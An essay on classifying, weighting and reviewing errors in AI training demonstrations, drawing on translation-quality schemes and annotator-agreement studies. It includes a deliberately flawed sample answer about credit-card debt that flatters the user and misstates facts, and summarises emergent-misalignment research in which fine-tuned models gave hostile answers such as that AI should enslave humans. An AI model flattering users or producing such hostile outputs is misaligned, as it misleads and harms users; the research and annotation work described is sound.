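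Some of the errors reappeared in trained models. T0 was trained on P3, and all its training examples from one template that asks whether two questions mean the same thing had empty answers. When the researchers used that template, T0 always returned an empty answer. In a second experiment, errors had almost no effect. The team trained one version of a three-billion-parameter model on 6,985 items, about 8% of which contained errors, and another on the same items with the errors corrected. The versions scored 35.7% and 35.9%, respectively, on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and the first even answered correctly on items whose training answers were wrong. But the scores came from tasks that were not in the training data, so an error tied to one task was unlikely to affect them.

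The T0 case suggests that a fault is most dangerous when it affects every demonstration of one kind. A reviewer who reads one demonstration at a time may miss such a pattern, which is a good reason to record the type of each error. A manager who counts errors by type, writer and kind of prompt could then notice it.

The researchers also tried to find errors automatically by flagging answers to which a model kept assigning low probability during training. They scored each method by how close to the top it ranked the errors. The best method scored 84% on the planted errors, where a random order would score 50%, but only 55% on Alpaca's natural errors, against 45% for a random order. Such a ranking might help a project decide what to review first, but it doesn't replace the reviewers.

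### What counts as missing?

Omissions are probably the most important errors for reviewers to mark. When Huawei's specialists revised Alpaca's answers, they added something far more often than they corrected a mistake. In a translation, an omission is easy to define as content that is in the source but missing from the translation. W3C has a separate error type, completeness, for texts that lack necessary content regardless of any source. Outside tasks such as summarizing, this is the only kind of omission a demonstration can have.

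It is hard to say what an answer must include. A reviewer could ask for another example, caveat or point of view in almost any answer. If reviewers marked every such omission as an error, writers would learn to pad their answers, and a model trained on those answers would learn to do the same.

One solution is that, before anyone reads the answer, the prompt's writer or a subject expert lists the few things a good answer must contain. The reviewer marks missing content only if it is on that list, or if the prompt or the guidelines explicitly require it. The reviewer records anything else they would have liked as a neutral comment.

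The list will sometimes be wrong, because its author may forget something or insist on one approach where several would work. It is better for the criteria to specify what the user needs to know than how the answer should put it, and reviewers need a way to challenge a bad criterion. Writing the lists also takes expert time, although prompts of the same kind could share most of a list.

Work on translation has tested a related idea, which adapts the error types to each text instead of the required content. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, used a language model to find errors in translations and varied which MQM types it looked for. One classifier let through translations that looked correct, and another chose up to three MQM dimensions for the rest. The evaluating model started with a short list of subtypes and got a longer one only for difficult cases. On Chinese-to-English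 translations, the results were:

| Subtypes given to the evaluating model | Share of marked words that were errors | Share of erroneous words that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Short list for every translation | 14.8% | 65.6% |
| Full list for every translation | 10.9% | 76.5% |
| List chosen for each translation | 22.3% | 69.8% |

With the full list of subtypes, the model found more errors but also marked more correct text as wrong. In one example, a translation turned the cultures of China and the West into "the cultural context of the Midwest". The model marked a ninth of the erroneous words without a list and all of them with the full list, but then more than two thirds of what it marked was correct. The model did better overall with the chosen lists, though some of the gain came from skipping translations that looked correct.

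Most translations needed only a few error dimensions. Two covered 97% of the errors the model could find in the Chinese-to-English set, and three covered 95% in an English-to-German set. However, the model did worse when it chose its own list of dimensions than when it relied on classifiers trained on marked translations.

All the evaluators in this experiment were models, and people may not imagine errors when given a long list. Still, a project can reasonably give reviewers a shorter list for a sum than for medical advice, as long as they can consult the full list when they find something unexpected. Xu and colleagues always chose from MQM's fixed types because they thought criteria written freely for each case could be uneven in coverage and detail. Lists of required content could be uneven in the same way. A project can limit this problem by keeping the error types the same for every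 prompt and varying only the required content, so that its counts remain comparable.

### Faults of the prompt

Writers often answer prompts that someone else wrote, and it would be unfair to penalize them for faults in those prompts. W3C's terminology allows for this by recording the root cause of an error separately from its type and severity. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) applied a similar separation to answers. Its experts read a human-written and a model-written answer to the same question and highlighted the errors in each. They could also highlight a misconception in the question, and they then noted whether the answers had corrected it.

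That last step is important because users do ask confused questions, and a bad prompt can lead to a good demonstration. *Donkii* argues that if a user wants the average of some numbers but forgets to include them, the model should ask for the numbers and not make them up. Reviewers should pass an answer that asks for the numbers, and mark invented numbers as an error in the answer.

A project could keep a separate record of prompt faults, in which the reviewer notes each fault and whether the answer dealt with it. These prompt faults would not count against the writer of the answer. If the prompt is too flawed to answer usefully, the reviewer can send it back to its author.

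Whether a prompt is faulty also depends on the model the project is training. *Donkii* counted items that needed an image or a web search as errors because it assumed a text-only model without tools. Many current models can use both, so the specification should list the capabilities the trained model will have.

### A short list, and how to choose from it

Even experienced reviewers often pick the wrong type. In *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) had an expert linguist check error marks on translations from English into Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The linguist found that 35.6% of the marks had the wrong type or were unnecessary, 23.8% had the wrong severity, and 13.2% covered the wrong stretch of text. One cause was that the list of error types was designed with European languages in mind and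 had no type for particles, the small words that show a noun's role in Japanese and Korean, so reviewers had been marking them as prepositions.

The team added the missing types and wrote guidelines with decision trees and a section on "tricky cases". Two reviewers who had labeled the same missing word in a Chinese sentence differently under two older lists agreed under the new one. But overall agreement did not improve consistently. The new list had 39 types and the older ones had 47 and 15, and none was best for every language. The list of 15 had so few kinds of mistranslation that reviewers resorted to "unintelligible", while the new list had four kinds that they couldn't reliably tell apart. Gaps and overlaps seem to cause more trouble than the length of the list alone.

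A short list is still worth having, because reviewers tend to disagree about types they seldom use. For demonstrations, ten types might be enough: the seven described above, plus missing content, language and style, and formatting. It would be sensible to check this list against a pilot. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong* (2026) drew up its types only after annotators had marked the errors. A model wrote a free-form explanation of why each marked passage was wrong. The researchers then grouped the explanations into 12 to 18 candidate types, adjusted the boundaries between them by hand, and gave each passage exactly one type. A project could derive types in the same way from its reviewers' comments on its first hundred demonstrations.

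Giving each passage one error type is a good rule, but giving a whole answer only one type hides its other errors. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) gives every wrong answer a single label. When several apply, it uses the first that fits in a fixed order: gaps in specialist knowledge, misunderstandings of the question, faulty logic, factual mistakes and bad formatting. This makes the labels consistent, but an answer with a knowledge gap and a formatting fault counts only as a knowledge gap. *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* (2025), which has 6 main categories and 15 finer ones, lists as a limitation that it doesn't account for errors that occur together. Reviewers who mark passages can record each error where it occurs.

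Error types should also describe what a reviewer can see in the text. *LLMEval-Fair* defines a logical error as one where the model has the relevant knowledge but reasons badly from it. A reviewer can't see what a writer knew, so it is easier to check whether the stated reasons are true and whether the conclusion follows from them.

It also helps to record an error's type separately from its severity, as *Experts, Errors, and Context* does. A wrong dose of medicine is then a false claim with high severity, and "unsafe help" is reserved for things the writer should not have provided at all. Two of the study's other rules are also useful. It limited reviewers to the five worst errors in a segment, and after a pilot it added a single label for segments too garbled to mark error by error. A demonstration that answers the wrong question entirely could similarly get one label, "off task", instead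 of a dozen separate marks.

For types that reviewers might confuse, a decision tree settles which one applies. The reviewer asks these questions about each fault and stops at the first that gives a type:

1. Does the fault lie in the prompt? Record it there, and continue only if the answer should have dealt with it.
2. Does the answer withhold help that the specification allows? Mark a needless refusal.
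3. Does it give help that the specification forbids? Mark unsafe help.
4. Is something absent? If the prompt or the guidelines explicitly ask for it, mark an unmet instruction. If only the list of criteria requires it, mark missing content. Otherwise, leave a neutral comment.
5. Does the answer draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its own reasons? Mark faulty reasoning.
6. Does a statement contradict the facts or a supplied text? Mark a false claim.
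7. Could the statement be true, but without enough support for such certainty? Mark false confidence.
8. Does it praise the user or the user's ideas without grounds? Mark flattery.
9. Does it break an explicit instruction in some other way? Mark an unmet instruction.
10. Is only the wording or the layout at fault? Mark language and style, or formatting.

Faulty reasoning comes before false claims because a conclusion that doesn't follow is often also false, and the writer needs to know the mistake is in the inference. If a conclusion follows correctly from a false claim, the reviewer marks only the claim, so that one mistake doesn't count twice. No one has tested this order on real demonstrations, and a pilot would probably change it.

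### An annotated demonstration

In this invented example, a user owes £2,000 on a credit card that charges 2% a month and has £2,000 in savings that earn 4% a year. The user plans to keep the savings and pay off the card slowly, asks whether this is sensible, and wants no financial jargon. The list of criteria says that the answer must compare the interest on the card and the savings, mention the option of paying off the card from the savings, and consider the need for money in an emergency. The writer's answer is:

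> What a brilliantly responsible plan! If you owe £2,000 for the whole year, the card will cost you £480 in interest, while your savings will earn £80. The savings therefore cover most of the cost of the debt, so you can leave them alone in case of an emergency. Pay at least the minimum on the card every month, and set up a direct debit so that you never miss a payment. Paying only the minimum won't increase the total interest you pay. As the balance amortises, it's interest will fall too, and you will be out of debt within two years. After that, you can add the money you were paying on the card to your savings.

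A reviewer who follows the decision tree would make seven marks:

| Passage | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What a brilliantly responsible plan!" | Flattery | The plan is expensive, so the praise has no basis |
| "The savings therefore cover most of the cost of the debt" | Faulty reasoning | Both figures are right, but £80 is only a sixth of £480 |
| "Paying only the minimum won't increase the total interest you pay" | False claim | Slower repayment means more interest |
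| "amortises" | Unmet instruction | The user asked for no jargon |
| "it's interest" | Language and style | The correct form is "its interest" |
| "you will be out of debt within two years" | False confidence | This may turn out to be true, but the user didn't say how much they will pay each month |
| End of the answer | Missing content | The answer never mentions paying off the card from the savings |

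The reviewer doesn't mark "so you can leave them alone", because that advice depends on the faulty conclusion just before it. The suggestion of a direct debit is good, but the writer gets no credit for it under any error type.

The missing option may matter most to the user, who would lose £400 a year while the debt stayed at £2,000. It is also the only error with no words to highlight. Without the list of criteria, one reviewer might have marked it as a serious gap and another considered it optional.

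## How heavily should each error count?

The answer about credit card debt has seven marked errors, ranging from a misplaced apostrophe to a missing option that would save the user £400 a year. If all errors counted the same, the writer would lose as much for the apostrophe as for the omission. If a reviewer rates the faulty reasoning, the false claim and the missing option as major and the other four errors as minor, the answer gets 3 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 19 penalty points under MQM's default weights. Under the defaults from ten years ago, it would have received 34.

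### Why the steps are steep

The LISA QA Model gave its three severity levels 1, 5 and 10 points. Experts whom MQM's developers consulted found these numbers too close together to guide reviewers, so MQM started with 1, 10 and 100. Its current defaults are 1, 5 and 25.

*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* recommends an exponential difference between severity levels, because risk and impact grow sharply with each level. On a flat scale, many harmless errors can outweigh a dangerous one. It takes eleven typing errors to outweigh a wrong medicine dose under the LISA points, and twenty-six under MQM's current points. This is a good argument for steep steps, but not for multiplying the points by five at each step rather than by four or ten.

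An agency can set the ratio between major and minor errors by asking clients how many of each they would accept. If a client would accept either ten minor errors or two major ones in 1,000 words, a major error counts as five minor ones for that client. If the client would accept only one major error instead of two, the ratio is ten, and the agency should change the default. This method doesn't work for critical errors, since hardly any client would accept even one.

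### What carmakers and examiners deduct

SAE J2450, the carmakers' scheme, has no separate weights for error types. It sets two prices for each type, which EC Innovations' *J2450*, a translation company's guide to the standard, lists in full:

| Error type | Serious | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong term | 5 | 2 |
| Syntax | 4 | 2 |
| Omission or addition | 4 | 2 |
| Word structure | 4 | 2 |
| Misspelling | 3 | 1 |
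| Miscellaneous | 3 | 1 |
| Punctuation | 2 | 1 |

An error is serious if it could harm a person, damage the product or the client's reputation, or lead to a major misunderstanding. The scheme counts numbers as terms, so a translation loses 5 points for a wrong tyre pressure that could cause a crash, the same as for five small misspellings.

Reviewers who can't decide between the two levels must choose serious, according to Milestone Localization's *Introduction to SAE J2450*. The J2450 weights are close together, so this rule adds at most 3 points to a doubtful error. Under MQM, moving an error from major to critical adds 20 points, so the same rule would fail many texts just because a reviewer was unsure.

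The American Translators Association (ATA) penalizes each error in its certification exam by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points. ATA's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2017) reserves the 8- and 16-point penalties for errors that affect meaning or usefulness. Grammar, punctuation and other mechanical errors receive at most 4 points, and spelling errors at most 2. If a misspelling seems to deserve more, the grader has to classify it as another type of error, presumably because it has changed the meaning.

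A passage fails at 18 points, so a single error of the worst kind doesn't fail a candidate, but that error plus one bad misspelling does. Few error-based schemes give any credit for good work, but here graders can subtract up to three points for exceptional translation, so a candidate with 20 error points can still pass.

The schemes differ widely in how many of the smallest errors they treat as equal to one of the worst:

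| Scheme | Points | Smallest errors that equal one of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J2450 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| LISA QA Model | 1, 5, 10 | 10 |
| ATA exam | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 |
| MQM, current default | 1, 5, 25 | 25 |
| MQM, original default | 1, 10, 100 | 100 |
| *Experts, Errors, and Context* | 0.1, 1, 5, 25 | 250 |

### When the weights change the verdict

Suppose one translation of a page has six minor errors, at 1 point each, and another has a single major error. The first translation is better if a major error counts 10 points and worse if it counts 5, even though the reviewer's marks are the same. Both values have been MQM defaults.

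When Freitag and his colleagues at Google adapted MQM for comparing translation systems in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, they fixed a minor error at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each value, they tested whether the ranking of systems was stable by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing random selections from the data and checking whether the result changes. A value of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

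The choice of weights probably mattered little for the study's own results. The study reports the average points that each of ten English-to-German translations lost for major and for minor errors, so the ranking can be roughly recalculated with other weights. If a major error counts 10 points, the order stays the same, except that two systems tie. If it counts 1 point, two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places. The three human translations come first every time. Each average covers 1,418 segments, and systems that make more major errors mostly make more minor ones too. A single demonstration has only a handful of errors, so its grade depends much more on the weights.

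The team also dropped the critical level, because what counts as critical depends on how the text will be used, and reviewers of general material would have had to guess. It set the low penalty for minor punctuation errors because professional translators tend to treat them as insignificant and software can correct them easily. But leaving out a comma that changes the meaning, such as the one in "Let's eat, grandma", still carries the full 5-point penalty.

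Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, also chose weights by stability. They scored English machine translations of emotional Chinese social media posts with four sets of points for error severity, and compared the rankings from two random subsets 1,000 times. Points of 1, 5 and 10 were the most stable, but their average correlation was only 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The other three sets scored about 0.05. The difference in severity points probably doesn't explain this gap, since raising a critical error from 10 points to 15 should leave most translations in the same order. How the team drew and compared the subsets may explain more of it.

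Even a convincing stability test would only find the weights that rank systems, or perhaps writers, most consistently. A demonstration project needs weights that reflect how much damage each error does, and these may differ from the most consistent ones.

### Do finer scales help?

A scale with only two or three levels gives very different errors the same rating. Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, tried to avoid this by having a language model score every marked passage out of 100, with a written description of what each range means. Kim compared this method, on Chinese-to-English translations, with an older one in which the model labels each error major or minor.

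The older method tended to overstate how severe errors were. On 1,000 segments split evenly between major and minor errors, it rated 64% as major and only 19% as minor. Its major ratings were correct 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the new 100-point version. It also never identified a flawless translation, while the new version identified only about 12% of them.

Most of this gain came from describing the scale rather than from giving it 100 points. Kim also tested versions with 4 and 8 points, and all three beat the older method in 8 of 12 comparisons. The fine scale did help produce scores that resembled people's overall ratings. On high-quality human translations, the best variant's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.35, compared with 0.10 for the older method and 0.16 for scores from human MQM marks. Kim attributes part of this to continuous scoring, which spreads the scores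 out instead of bunching them at one end.

A human reviewer would struggle to explain why an error deserves 62 rather than 66. For demonstrations, it seems more useful to keep MQM's four levels and describe each one well, with examples.

### Harm to a reader and harm to a model

All of these schemes measure severity by how an error affects someone who reads or uses the text, so the definition depends on the task. Qian and colleagues, for instance, considered only the emotion of a post. A minor error shifts the emotion slightly, a major error changes it to a different one, and a critical error changes it to an extreme or opposite one.

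Demonstrations need their own definition of error severity because the people at risk are the trained model's users, not the demonstrations' readers. A wrong dose in a medicine leaflet harms a patient who follows it, but one in a demonstration harms someone only after a model has learned something from it and passed that on to a user. The model may learn the wrong dose, a habit of stating doses without checking, or nothing much.

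A flaw that recurs in the same form is probably more likely to stick than accidental typing errors. Each token in an answer shifts the model slightly during training, and a recurring flaw shifts it in the same direction every time. Typing errors fall on different words and shift it in different directions, and the model has already seen the correct spellings many times. The Polish project needed fewer than 100 e-mails to teach its models a convention about capital letters, which a reviewer would call minor in any single e-mail.

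In the credit card answer, "What a brilliantly responsible plan!" may well be a worse error for training than the claim about minimum payments. By the usual definition the flattery is minor, since the user loses little by reading it, and the claim is major. But a writer could open almost any answer with similar praise, and a model that learned to do so would flatter users on every subject. The claim concerns a single fact, and the model has probably read correct statements of it many times.

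### What particular flaws do in training

Some experiments have each isolated one kind of flaw in fine-tuning data and measured its effect. They don't cover every type of error that reviewers might mark, but several results conflict with ordinary ideas of severity.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* describes a 2024 experiment at Google on a flaw that no reviewer would mark, a correct answer that the model doesn't already know. Gekhman and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023, on short factual questions with correct answers. Before training, they asked the model each question repeatedly and classed a fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts while keeping the amount of training data the same.

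The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it got more questions wrong about facts it had known before. After full training on unknown facts alone, it answered 25.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 43.2% after training on facts that it had sometimes got right. Stopping the training on unknown facts early raised the score to 37.5%. One explanation is that the model learned to answer with things it had no basis for knowing.

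Every demonstration in that experiment would have received a perfect score. This is awkward for projects that hire experts because they know things the model doesn't. The experiment used one-line answers and a model that is now old, so it doesn't show that expert writing is harmful. It does suggest that a project should ask the model some of the questions before training and, if a large share of the facts are unfamiliar to it, monitor that as a property of the dataset. Writers shouldn't lose points for including those facts.

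Wrong answers in demonstrations can do little harm. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions written by another model. When all the solutions ended in a wrong answer, the trained model's accuracy was only 3.2% lower than with correct ones. Putting two thirds of the reasoning steps out of order did more harm, lowering accuracy on a set of competition problems by 13.3%. The model evidently learned more from how the solution proceeded than from the final answer, which takes up only a few tokens at the end of a very long text, although a reader would mind a wrong answer most. Errors also had a small effect in the *Donkii* experiment, in which about 8% of the items were faulty.

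Other narrow faults change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code with no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

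The control experiment is the most useful part for setting weights. The team trained another copy of the model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class, and that copy did not become hostile. Whether the code did damage depended on the request, so no reviewer could have assigned the right severity from the answer alone.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later found the same effect with bad advice in ordinary prose, which is closer to what demonstration writers produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they trained models on narrow sets of harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

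In these experiments, all or nearly all of the training answers were bad, whereas in a real project most would be sound. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misaligned behaviour appeared only once the share of incorrect answers reached a threshold, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters depending on the subject. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Occasional bad advice is therefore unlikely to turn a model hostile, although the model may still learn the advice.

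None of these studies tested typos or flattery. The idea that a model learns little from typos and a lot from flattery is still an inference from how training works.

### Fitting weights to an outcome

A project could try to measure its error weights instead of choosing them. In translation, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest example. It examines tests used to compare language models. Many of these tests exist in other languages only as machine translations, and an error can make a question unanswerable. In one Slovenian item, the translation changed feet to metres, which ruined the calculation.

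The team took 651 translated test items and recorded whether each of eight models answered them correctly, both in English and in translation. Four language models marked the translation errors. The researchers then fitted this equation:

P(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and E is 1 if the same model solved the item in English. C accounts for differences between languages, tests and models, and the function σ converts the sum into a probability. The coefficient β₁ reflects how much a translation error lowers the chance of a correct answer, all else being equal.

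Accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower on items with faulty translations, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among items that the tested model had solved in English, it was 6 to 11 points lower. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of the cases, so by its marks, translation errors lowered overall measured accuracy by about 4.3 points. Faults in the English originals had a smaller effect, mostly indistinguishable from zero.

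The result is a correlation, and items that are difficult to translate may also be difficult to answer in that language. Even GPT-5.2, which came closest to the professional translators' marks, often disagreed with them about which words were wrong. Thellmann and colleagues also ignored severity, so a clumsy phrase and a changed unit both set T to 1. Someone could extend the method by giving each severity level its own term. If a major error lowered accuracy by 10 points and a minor one by 2, the data would support counting a major error five times as heavily as a minor one.

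The step to demonstrations is harder because the outcome belongs to a whole training run. Thousands of demonstrations produce one model, and its test score can't say which of them helped. A project would have to train many small models on datasets with different known shares of each flaw, and then fit something like this:

outcome = b₀ − (b₁ × share with flaw 1) − (b₂ × share with flaw 2) − …

Gekhman and colleagues fitted an equation for how unfamiliar facts in training data affect accuracy, and its coefficients are, in effect, measured weights. The equation put baseline accuracy at 36.9%. Learning a training set made up entirely of known facts raised accuracy by 7.3 points, while learning one made up entirely of unknown facts lowered it by 8.3 points. The equation explained 86% of the variation between runs.

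If several flaws were measured, the ratios between their coefficients would give the penalty points. If language errors in every answer lower accuracy by 1 point and invented claims in every answer lower it by 12, an invented claim should count twelve times as much as a language error. But a straight line can't describe a flaw that has no effect until it appears in a quarter of the data. The weights would also depend on the outcome the project measured. Flattery, for example, might not lower scores on a test of factual knowledge at all.

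Until someone runs such experiments, MQM's formula offers a reasonable compromise, since it multiplies severity points by a weight for the error type. Severity can keep its usual meaning, the harm to a user who received this answer, while the type weight expresses a guess about how easily a model would pick up the flaw and spread it. The credit card answer might then score like this, with invented type weights:

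| Error | Severity points | Type weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty reasoning | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| False claim | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unmet instruction (jargon) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language and style | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False confidence | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Missing content | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | | **24.5** |

The flattery now accounts for a fifth of the penalty instead of a nineteenth. If later evidence shows that 5 is the wrong weight, the project can change it and rescore its archive.

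### Which flaws should reject a demonstration outright?

In many translation assessment systems, one critical error fails the whole text. The case for a similar rule is stronger for demonstrations. A translation agency can't deliver a manual with a page missing, but a training set can do without any one item, and the project loses only what it paid for that item.

That can still be a lot of money, so it matters whether the flaw is easy to repair. A reviewer can correct "it's interest" in seconds, so discarding a careful answer because of it would be wasteful.

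Since "critical" was too vague for the researchers at Google, a project should probably name the flaws that lead to rejection. Four seem to belong on the list:

- **Unsafe help.** The answer gives something that the specification forbids, and correcting its details would only make it more useful to the wrong person.
- **Dangerous errors.** A user who followed the answer could suffer serious physical, legal or financial harm, as with a wrong dose. An omission can be just as dangerous as a false claim.
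- **Invented evidence.** The writer cites a source, quotation or test result that doesn't exist. Besides the false claim itself, this teaches the model to produce support on demand.
- **Empty or off-task answers.** There is nothing to repair, and a model can learn to give empty answers, as T0 did.

The credit card answer isn't clearly on the list, because its advice could cost the user £400 a year and reviewers would disagree about whether that is serious financial harm. The project could set a minimum amount in the specification or send borderline cases to a second reviewer. The carmakers' rule of choosing the higher level when in doubt would be too strict here, since it would reject every answer a reviewer hesitated over. In any case, with 19 penalty points in about 120 words, the answer would fail under any tolerance a client is likely to set.

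Rejecting an item removes one bad example, but the evidence from training suggests that most of the damage comes from repeated errors. So when a reviewer finds an invented source, the manager should also check the writer's other answers, including those that have already passed.

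## How reliable are error-based scores of translations?

Severity points, type weights and pass marks all depend on the reviewer's annotations. In the example of the 1,200-word translation, changing one annotation turned a fail into a pass. Such a score is defensible only if another reviewer would have made roughly the same annotations and the text is long enough that one error more or less doesn't decide the result. Researchers have measured both, and the results for short texts are discouraging.

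### How often do two reviewers mark the same error?

The broadest recent evidence comes from Apple, where researchers wanted to know whether language models could replace human reviewers and so had to measure how well the humans agreed. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used three datasets:

- MQM marks from the Conference on Machine Translation's 2023 competition, for English to German and Chinese to English, with three independent readings of each passage.
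- Apple's own MQM marks on translated web pages in 70 language pairs, with two independent readings.
- ESA scores from the conference's 2025 competition, in 14 language pairs.

Most of the passages were much longer than a sentence. The English ones in the two MQM datasets averaged about 140 words.

Krippendorff's alpha for the scores was below the usual minimum of 0.667 in nearly every setting. Only a few of the 70 language pairs reached it, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. The clearest exception in the ESA data was English to Egyptian Arabic, where alpha was above 0.90 for every kind of text. However, about 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, which reviewers had been told to score zero. They agreed because the fault was obvious and affected the whole text. Reviewers of demonstrations would probably agree just as well about answers in the wrong language,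 but a project can catch those without a scoring system.

Alpha compares scores. To compare the marks themselves, the researchers used a measure called F1, which for two reviewers works out roughly as:

F1 = (2 × marks that match) ÷ (marks by reviewer A + marks by reviewer B)

If A marks ten passages, B marks six, and four of them coincide, F1 is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5. If every mark has a partner, F1 is 1. In the most lenient version, two marks match if they share a single character, whatever type and severity the reviewers gave them. These are some of the results for human reviewers on the 2023 data:

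| What had to match | F1 |
|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 |
| Overlap, and both call it major | 0.45 |
| Overlap, and both call it a mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Overlap, and both call it minor | 0.33 |
| Overlap, and both call it awkward wording | 0.19 |
| Overlap, and both call it a spelling error | 0.14 |
| Overlap, and both call it an error of register (the level of formality) | 0.00 |

Only about half of the errors one reviewer marked had any counterpart in another reviewer's work. On Apple's 70 language pairs, the overall figure was lower, at 0.36, and reviewers matched less often on major errors (0.20) than on minor ones (0.27). Reviewers also seldom agreed that a passage was free of errors (F1 of 0.10 on the 2023 data and 0.18 on Apple's).

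F1 is low for rare error types partly because a handful of mismatches can bring it close to zero. The low scores are still a problem for a manager who wants to count errors by type. Flattery, like register, is a matter of tone. If reviewers are as inconsistent about flattery as translation annotators are about register, a writer's flattery count may depend mainly on who did the reviewing.

Almaghout and colleagues doubt that 0.667 is a realistic agreement threshold for such a difficult and subjective task, and call for research on how much agreement reviewers can achieve. They may well be right, but lowering the threshold wouldn't change the marks. A writer whose text failed would still have a good chance of getting a different result from another reviewer.

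### What happens when reviewers take more time

Some of the disagreement may come from haste. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, commissioned new reviews of English-to-Russian translations from the conference's 2024 competition. They used 497 passages, averaging about 35 words, from each of the seven top-rated systems and one human translation.

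The study compared three groups of reviewers. The conference's own reviewers had used ESA. In-house reviewers, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English, followed almost the same ESA procedure but had extra examples of major and minor errors. The third group, 13 professional translators, used a new scheme called RATE. It has ten main error categories and five severity levels, and reviewers also score accuracy and fluency separately.

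| Reviewers | Median time per passage | Errors per passage | Major errors per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference (ESA) | 0.57 minutes | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house (ESA) | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators (RATE) | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The conference's reviewers spent 34 seconds on a typical passage and found about a seventh of the errors that the translators found. The largest difference in errors found was between the two groups that used ESA, so the scheme can't explain most of the gap. Differences in the people, their instructions and the time they took probably explain most of it.

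The translators took more than twice as long as the in-house group but found hardly any more major errors, and most of the extra errors they marked were minor. This is still a weak argument for using the cheaper in-house reviewers, because the two groups often marked different things. The in-house marks covered only 52% of the translators' marks. Even within the in-house group, when three people read each passage independently, their marks overlapped by only 59%.

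The conference reviewers' marks covered 21% of the translators' marks, while the translators' marks covered 90% of the reviewers'. The 90% figure is inflated because the calculation treats a passage as fully covered if the reviewers marked nothing in it.

The choice of reviewers also affected the rankings. The table gives the average penalty per passage for five of the eight translations, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The rank among all eight is in brackets.

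| Translation | Conference | In-house | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.99 (1st) | 10.01 (4th) | 9.38 (3rd) |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.06 (2nd) | 7.56 (1st) | 9.27 (2nd) |
| Dubformer | 1.23 (4th) | 7.60 (2nd) | 8.21 (1st) |
| Yandex | 1.47 (6th) | 9.93 (3rd) | 11.15 (5th) |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.06 (8th) | 13.73 (8th) | 16.02 (8th) |

All three groups ranked the same two systems last. The rankings differed at the top, where the human translation fell from first place to third under the translators' marks. The conference and the translators agreed on the order of 23 of the 28 possible pairs. The translators' marks separated all eight translations by a statistically significant margin, while the conference's marks separated them into only four groups.

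Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was in the comparison and rose from sixth place to third with the in-house reviewers and to fifth with the translators. Although it didn't come first with any group of evaluators and the team published the data, outside researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on the new ranking. Popov and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't afford to have the same people try every scheme, so nobody can tell how much of the translators' thoroughness came from RATE. A longer list of errors also isn't necessarily better, since some of the additions may be matters of taste.

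This thoroughness is expensive. The translators earned twice the in-house reviewers' hourly rate and took about 11 seconds per word. At that pace, a 300-word demonstration would take nearly an hour to review.

### Is disagreement part of language?

Members of the MQM Council don't regard low agreement as a defect, and *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* calls it "a feature". It argues that a text only conveys an intended meaning, which readers have to reconstruct from their own education and experience. Because most sentences allow more than one reading, two competent linguists can reasonably disagree about whether a sentence contains an error, where the error begins and how bad it is. On this view, what matters is that trained linguists tend to agree about larger samples.

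The first version of the paper, from May 2024, made a stronger claim, describing disagreements about errors as "inherent in language itself". The August version is easier to defend because it instead lists possible causes, including the difficulty of the task, the ambiguity of the text, the quality of the translation and subjectivity.

The evidence supports the Council on one point. Reviewers who disagree about individual passages can still produce similar rankings, as the 23 pairs out of 28 suggest, and ESA and MQM agreed even more closely in the earlier English-to-German experiment. Similar rankings are likely if much of the disagreement is random, because differences in how harshly reviewers judge each passage then partly cancel out in the average.

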